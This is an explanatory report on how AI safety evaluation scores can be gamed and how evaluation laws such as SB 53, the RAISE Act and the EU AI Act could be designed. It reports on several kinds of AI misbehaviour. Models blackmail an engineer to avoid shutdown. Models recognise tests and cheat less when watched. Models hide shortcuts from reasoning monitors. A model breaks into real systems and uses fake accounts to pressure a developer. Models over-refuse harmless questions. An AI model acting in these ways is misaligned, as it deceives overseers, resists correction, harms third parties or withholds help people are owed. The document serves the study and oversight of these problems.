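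The transparency scores offer indirect evidence of pressure from business customers. The four companies in the 2025 edition that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the other nine averaged 29. Business customers may demand more information before they sign a contract. However, Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, and a company can be open with its customers even if none of them have read the index. Stanford HAI reported that 60% of businesses surveyed named the EU's data protection law as an influence on their responsible AI practices, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The question covered regulation and formal standards, so the answers are little evidence of whether scores matter.

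MLCommons also plans to offer developers private benchmarks for practice as well as official tests. If developers pay for both, MLCommons could face the same conflict of interest as the European laboratories that carmakers paid to test their cars. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which make AI models.

Insurers could charge more to cover a business that relies on a poorly graded model, and investors could avoid a company with a poor record. American insurers already fund their own crash tests, so this is plausible. But no publisher of the main AI scores names an insurer or investor that uses its scores.

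The clearest outside response has come from lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index influenced the EU AI Act's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. They are describing the influence of their own project, but a disclosure metric could plausibly shape law in this way. Trans fat labels in the United States also came before a stricter rule. Laws now influence safety scores too, since the AI Safety Index gives its reviewers a summary of relevant laws to help them judge companies.

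Employees may be the audience that matters most inside a company. Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting internal discussions, although he has an interest in saying so. The transparency researchers have firmer evidence. In 2024 they worked with employees at many companies for several months, and some companies set up internal processes to prepare their reports. That would fit the finding that surgeons improved partly because they cared how they compared with their peers. All nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025 wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral left the initial report to the researchers in 2025.

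## Can an AI model score well on safety without being safer?

Yes, and it can happen even when nobody is trying to cheat. Most of the ways that firms game food labels, car ratings and hospital report cards have some counterpart in AI. Unlike a cereal, an AI model can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it.

| Form of gaming | Earlier example | Nearest match in AI |
|---|---|---|
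| Choosing favourable results | Hyundai and Kia's fuel tests, according to the US government | Testing many versions of a model and publishing one score |
| Tuning to the test | Cars with only the driver's side strengthened | Training a model on cases like those in the test |
| Ingredient substitution | Sweeteners in place of sugar | Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention in place of ones it does |
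| Leaving the scheme | Danone's drinkable yogurt | Releasing a model without the usual report or outside test |
| Patient selection | Surgeons turning away very sick patients | Possibly, models refusing harmless questions |
| Misreporting | Falls that nursing homes left out | No clear match |

### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score, and the resulting ranking is very influential in the industry. The ranking measures which answers people like, not safety, but it shows how selective reporting can work in AI.

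In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and then published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

Testing many versions helps a company partly through luck. Every score has a margin of error, so the highest of several scores is probably too high. If the versions are identical, then on average

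best score = true score + k × standard error

where k is about 0.6 for the best of two versions, 1.5 for the best of ten and 2 for the best of 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points either way. That margin implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Even the 17 points between the two copies left room for four other models in the ranking.

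A company also gains if voters really prefer some versions to others. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

The size of the overall gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50, which is inconsistent. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the 100-point figure rests on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this fades as new votes come in. It also said that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that the identical copies differed by no more than expected by chance.

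Arena is right about the identical copies, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of chance. New votes remove the luck but not the advantage of picking the version that this particular crowd prefers. Arena considers that advantage a good thing because it helps companies find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena had not answered the main point, that companies can hide the scores of the versions that did badly. Arena did promise to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so the study isn't neutral either.

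A developer can also make a model look safer by choosing which test runs to report. It usually publishes its own results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. An outsider would need the unpublished runs to find out whether the developer had picked the best ones.

### Training on the test

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, its win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5% with no such data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model marks the answers, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard. The result still clearly shows that a model can get better at one test without getting much better in general.

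The best evidence on safety comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 it published tests in which some AI models, placed in invented dilemmas, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

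| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | close to zero |

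Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the advice data did improve the audit results, although in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Kutasov and colleagues also got good results by training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

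Anthropic released a model with this problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The blackmail score alone made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues do not rule out training on a test. If the fault is narrow, such as one known trick for bypassing a safeguard, training on that trick is a sensible fix. The blackmail test was different because it sampled a much broader failing. Crash tests raise a similar issue, since strengthening the driver's side protected drivers but gave little indication of how safe the passenger seat was.

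A second Anthropic study supports the finding that broader training carries over. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual safety training. However, both studies come from one company. Kutasov and colleagues also worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out failures they did not test for.

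The effect of test questions leaking into training data is harder to judge, because companies disclose too little about the overlap.

### Shortcuts that disappear from view

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, often with the help of another AI model, to look for misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning accurately reflects what the model does.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its behaviour. In 2025 work on monitoring reasoning models, OpenAI researchers found that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly, and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. If a penalty leaves it taking 90 and mentioning 20, the number it mentions falls by 75%, but the number it takes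 falls by only 10%.

A count of openly discussed shortcuts would then greatly overstate the improvement. Chile's food makers knew they were replacing sugar with sweeteners, but training can produce this kind of substitution without anyone intending it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before release, is worried that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

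### Scores that mostly follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because the model became more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the ability score. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and 0% would mean no relation.

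Scores on two tests that researchers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated closely with ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. The 12 ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another ability test. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also correlated with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

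A safety score that correlates highly with ability can still reflect a real improvement. A more capable model is less likely to cause an accident through a simple mistake, although it can do more harm if someone misuses it. But the score is then a poor measure of how much work the developer did on safety. Testers could compare a safety score with the score expected from a model's ability, much as New York adjusted surgeons' death rates for how sick their patients were. Ren and colleagues propose a simpler step: anyone who publishes a safety test should also report its correlation with ability.

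The models in that study are now old, and tests have changed since. Many newer tests have a model act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, and greater ability does not guarantee a good result. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is far more capable than anything Ren and colleagues tested, yet it was the most aggressive model in recent tests by Anthropic and AISI, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More capable models are also better at recognising tests, which affects their scores.

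### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Food has no equivalent. The closest case among cars is Volkswagen's diesels, but engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls, whereas an AI model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone programming it.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that models often write that a situation looks like a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour. Anthropic tries to measure how often the belief that it is being tested affects a model's choices, using readings of its internal activity. By that measure, awareness affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude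 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. The post mainly criticises the system card for giving little information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, like American ones, could recognise safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 60% for one of them, Kimi K2.6. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of the tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

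Awareness of a test could make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick outside experiment, provides the clearest sign of this. It gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
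|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model's behavior hardly changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat much less than other models across a set of such tasks, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed to catch cheating. The author calls the findings very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

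But awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests presented an agent with a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

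Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling them a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. That fits the experiment on Fable 5.2, in which the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. Results seem to depend more on what a model infers about a test's purpose than on whether it detects a test. If so, a published score could be too high or too low, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

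A mistaken belief about a test can also cause real damage. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

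Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well due to that suspicion.

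Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the improvement is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether it came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

### Missing results, refusals and false reports

AI developers can leave a disclosure scheme, much as Danone left Nutri-Score. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short report on a model's abilities and limits. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent breach of Google's public promises, including one made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, but the results were not public.

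According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The release came about a month after the institute published its account of the hacking incident. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but it left the public without a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

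Refusing questions may be a chatbot's counterpart to patient selection. A chatbot that refused every question would get an excellent score on a test that counts only harmful answers, but it would not help people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as a nurse checking how much of a drug is dangerous. This is a reason to measure helpfulness alongside safety, but it does not show that any developer has made a model refuse more to raise its score.

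The cases above involve real results that companies selected or training distorted, not results that developers invented. This is only mildly reassuring. Researchers discovered the nursing homes' unreported falls through hospital bills for the injuries, but most AI safety tests leave no separate record that could expose an invented result.

### Deliberate gaming and side effects of training

Companies are more directly responsible for some of these distortions than for others. A company chooses to publish the best of 27 versions, whether it sees that as gaming or as ordinary product testing, and it chooses to release a model without a report. But a developer that penalises a model's written reasoning may only want better behaviour, and models' awareness of being tested has grown as they have become more capable.

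Anthropic's training on blackmail scenarios falls in between. The company chose to train on cases like the test, but it wanted to stop the behaviour, not just improve the score. When separate audits showed that the training had not generalised, Anthropic changed its methods and published the result. A company less interested in the audits could have stopped once it had a good score.

The right remedy depends on the cause. The threat of a fine might stop a company from hiding bad results, but it cannot stop a side effect of training that the company doesn't know about. Finding such a side effect requires a second measurement that the training did not target. A side effect misleads people who rely on the score as much as deliberate deception does. A company can also knowingly benefit from one by advertising a score after learning that the model probably recognised the test.

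### Where tests have made models safer

The blackmail test is also the best example of a score leading to a real improvement. When Claude 4 did badly on it, Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause and found that Anthropic's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas the test had the model act on its own, reading and sending emails. Anthropic broadened the training, partly by adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations, even though the model didn't need to use them. Since Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's models have done better on both the test and separate audits.

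The separate audits make the improvement convincing, just as fuel use on the road was a better guide to European cars' efficiency than the official test. But Anthropic ran both the test and the audits, and it was already checking the model's behaviour during training. The improvement therefore shows that a test can help a developer find a fault. It is weaker evidence about whether a public ranking would have pushed Anthropic to fix one.

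Arena's defence of private testing partly applies to safety tests too. Developers need to try out several versions of a model, and a test that helps them choose a better one is useful. Ranking the versions by safety could also help, provided the developer then runs a fresh test on the one it picks.

Fable 5.2's lower cheating rate may be partly real as well. Without the line about a benchmark, it cheated in 34% of attempts, compared with 57% for Fable 5.1. Some of that difference could come from the newer model recognising the trap unaided, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from a real improvement.

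Developers have begun to check test scores against ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that look for failures. Hsu and Arnesen's team has also started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This resembles the fuel meters that the EU now requires in new cars, but carmakers must report the readings to the authorities, while OpenAI decides what to publish about its own models.

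## What should laws that require AI evaluation results ask for?

These laws should ask for the evidence behind a developer's safety claims and give someone outside the company the right to check it. Current laws go only part of the way, since they mostly let a developer run its own tests and describe the results in its own words. Nursing homes and European carmakers once had similarly loose supervision, and their published figures turned out to be too favorable.

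### What the rules require as of December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk and what they found. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

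New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, lawmakers adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they also dropped a requirement for third-party audits from earlier drafts. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists failing to publish a required document and making a prohibited statement among the violations that carry a fine. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, while California's law provides less scope for such rules.

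The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies may sign a more detailed code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also normally use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

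| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summary of training data, and under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed |
| Officials only | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Full model reports and serious incidents |
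| Who tests | The developer, which must state how far outsiders took part | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code. The AI Office can also test |
| Largest fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. But the European fine applies to misleading information given to the Commission, while SB 53 also bans misleading the public about catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

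Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden much state law.

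### A report instead of a score

None of the laws in force requires developers to publish a standard score. SB 53 opens with a call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but lets each developer choose its own tests and set its own danger thresholds. AI companies therefore have no common cutoff to aim for, unlike cereal makers, who can remove a warning label by cutting half a gram of sugar.

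Outsiders also have much less to compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model completed 12% of the steps in a test of weapons knowledge, while a rival reports that experts saw no meaningful increase in risk. A customer or insurer who wanted to reward the safer company could not tell which it was, and the company that gave a number may look worse for having done so.

Reports can reveal problems that a score would miss. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the model would not have found this, because the fault was in how the company had set up its systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also sets out its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues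 aims its developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. It lists the argument's weak points, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A law based on each company's own framework can also reward modest promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes, and a vague framework is easier to obey than a strict one. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accuses Anthropic of writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding rules for models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Whatever Anthropic's motives, the law gives every developer a reason to promise less.

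The simplest fix would be to require every large developer to report the same short list of results in the same form, alongside its own longer report. Firms could game these common figures, but the longer report would make that easier to notice.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are the best available example of what outside reviewers can find and what they can keep from the public.

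In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, but still agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence had appeared by then, including METR's own tests.

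In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that misalignment risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

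METR had much better access for its November work. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

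Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as METR explains, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table describing which evidence it could and could not discuss.

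The private and public versions of Anthropic's August report also differed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

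In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models, so the review may not have prompted the change.

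METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict of low risk each time. The public would have learned only that from a pass mark, and not about the miscounted survey, the weaker monitoring or the figure of 1.97.

### Who must report, and who checks

Voluntary schemes tend to lose the products that would score worst, as Nutri-Score did when Danone took the grade off its drinkable yogurt. AI developers can also opt out where participation is voluntary. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, although the AI Act's duties still apply to it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to submit a model to an outside tester. Compulsory coverage should also include models that a company uses only internally. Brinsa points out that such a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation.

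Deciding which developers to cover is difficult. California's limits are notches, like the cutoffs in the Gas Guzzler Tax. A developer with $499 million in revenue avoids the fuller duties, and a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations is exempt from the reporting rules. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies and the computing power used in later rounds of training, which closes two obvious loopholes. But companies keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, so a model below the limit can be as dangerous as one above it. A limit based on what models can do would target dangerous models better, but a regulator would first have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied.

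Covering every developer would burden small ones most, because a company with 20 staff cannot easily write the kind of risk assessment that a company with thousands can. For this reason, the California Legislature exempted smaller developers from the fuller duties, but it acknowledged that their models may one day need separate legislation.

Evidence from other industries most strongly supports outside measurement. Payroll checks showed that many nursing homes had reported more staff than they paid, and METR found problems at Anthropic that the company's own report had not made public. Preparing for an outside check can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the company's models did, for hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet by mistake.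 The search found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic discovered a fourth only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, because the first search had missed a set of records.

Evaluation takes fairly little labor. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. Access is harder to arrange because evaluators need confidential records that a company has good reasons to protect, and each outsider with access adds some risk of a leak.

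Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do this job because it has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. It also receives free model access and computing credits from the companies it studies. METR's reviews have been critical enough to be evidence against the suspicion that it flatters Anthropic. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact the results, and European carmakers had a similar advantage when they paid the laboratories that tested their cars.

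A law could remove much of this problem by letting the regulator choose the evaluator, collect the fee and guarantee access. New York's act already charges large developers to help pay for oversight. Evaluators could still be too lenient. Los Angeles paid its own restaurant inspectors, and many overlooked a violation when a grade was at stake.

### Choosing the tests and publishing the results

Developers who know a test's questions can train on them, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test. A regulator can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, as MLCommons does, and replacing part of the set every year.

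Rotating the test questions also helps reveal gaming. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests from last year's set and 80% from an equally hard new set. The 15-point gap suggests that the developer trained on the old questions, deliberately or by accident. A regulator could publish both figures.

If test questions are secret, outside researchers cannot criticise them, so a badly designed test could stay in use for years. When testers run the questions on a developer's own computers, the developer will also see them, and can keep them unless a contract forbids it.

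Publishing the measured value instead of a pass-or-fail result takes almost no extra work, and it shows readers how close the result is to the threshold. Anthropic's public report said "not yet by a factor of 2", so a reader would have concluded that the company was below the threshold. But one indicator stood at 1.97, and the uncertainty was far larger than the remaining 0.03. METR estimated the speed-up in Anthropic's test scores at 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data.

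Small tests create the same false precision. Suppose a developer makes 50 attempts to get weapons advice from a model, succeeds four times and reports a success rate "below 10%". The observed rate is 8%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Reporting "4 out of 50" lets a reader calculate that range.

Deciding when a danger is serious enough to require action, such as tighter security or a delayed release, still requires a threshold. A law could keep the threshold as a trigger for those duties but require developers to publish the measurement they compare against it. Some measurements should go only to the regulator, because publishing which model gives the best help with a weapon would also inform people looking for that help.

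Scheduled tightening is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Chile's staged limits gave food makers time to plan, but European carmakers have lobbied against the next scheduled correction for plug-in hybrids. With a schedule, the stricter rule takes effect by default, though companies can still lobby against it.

SB 53 contains no such schedule. A company must review its framework every year, but it may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. That requirement did not stop the four leading American developers from retreating from their promises to pause, although some of those changes came before the law applied. One objection to fixed future limits is that nobody knows what models will be able to do in three years, so a number that looked strict in 2026 could be meaningless by 2028 or could forbid something harmless.

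Legislators could instead schedule the review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions, such as the computing power threshold, but the legislature would still have to act on the advice. New York's new office may be able to respond faster because it can write rules itself.

### Hard cases, unmeasured harms and real incidents

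New York's published angioplasty results leave out patients in shock, and a similar exclusion in AI evaluations would protect developers whose users ask alarming but legitimate questions. A model for biomedical researchers will discuss viruses in more detail than one for schoolchildren, and if a test counted every such answer as harmful, the developer would score better by turning researchers away. So far the evidence for such exclusions comes only from hospitals.

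One sensible rule would require developers to report each dangerous ability twice, once with the safeguards that ordinary users face and once without them. Testers already remove safeguards in some cases, and Anthropic describes this as standard for hacking tests. The second result matters most when anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards. Running two sets of tests costs more, and the gap between the results could mislead readers if the testers were poor at getting around the safeguards.

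Exceptions also let companies classify events in their own favour, as doctors can with borderline cases of shock. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a critical safety incident, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception is reasonable, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run those tests, but the developer is the first to judge which kind of event occurred.

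Harms that a metric leaves out need separate attention. Chilean cereals lost sugar but gained salt, and researchers noticed only because they had recorded other nutrients. A regulator of AI could set aside part of each evaluation for problems not on the standard list. Ajeya Cotra of METR makes a broader version of this proposal in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, so investigators should look for new evidence instead of auditing the claims.

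Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who gain much less from fast progress, could judge the results. It would also be easier to spot an evaluator that was too friendly to the company. METR would be a natural choice for such work, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the November redactions show what happens without publication. Open-ended investigation has no natural end, though, and a developer could easily satisfy a legal duty to "look for other harms" with a token effort. A law that gave the task to outside investigators with a fixed budget would be easier to enforce than one that required each developer to investigate itself.

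Real incidents provide a check on evaluation results, as hospital bills did for nursing homes. After the fourth break-in was discovered, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Automated review makes checks on this scale practical, although here the company used its own model to review transcripts from related models.

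SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of the four. Except for deception aimed at the developer, its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Reports that do reach California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare them with test results. A better rule would also cover near misses, such as an unauthorised break-in that did little damage, and require officials to publish regular counts without identifying details.

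The main objection is that companies that search carefully will find more incidents and look worse. Nursing homes that reported their falls honestly had the same problem when others left falls out of their reports. Publishing the number of records searched beside the number of incidents found would help, as would penalising companies much more heavily for concealing incidents than for finding them.

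### Where the comparison with food and cars fails

**Rare and severe harms.** Surgeons' death rates are noisy, but patients die every year and the state can count them. Catastrophic AI incidents may be so rare that the absence of one is almost uninformative. If incidents happen independently, then after a quiet period

highest plausible yearly rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without an incident

where "plausible" means that the data cannot rule it out with 95% confidence. Five quiet years are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.6 a year, or more than one catastrophe every two years. Near misses are more frequent, but they help only if they resemble the events people fear. The victims of a catastrophe would also mostly be people who never chose the product, so customers have less reason to switch than they do with a sugary cereal.

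Ho could detect lenient grading in San Diego because the city had thousands of graded restaurants. With fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, no statistical test could detect a similar pattern, and a comparison group like Israel's foreign food makers is hard to find. But the small number makes close supervision practical. At METR's level of staffing, assessing ten companies once a year would take the equivalent of about five or six full-time people.

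AI evaluation results go out of date quickly because companies replace their leading models several times a year. New York's surgery results could be years old when they came out, but many of the surgeons were still operating. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report covered models from mid-July, a delay of nearly four months. Publishing a report at release, as SB 53 requires, partly solves this but leaves outsiders no time to check it first. Monitoring a company continuously would be faster than reviewing each model, but it would require much deeper access.

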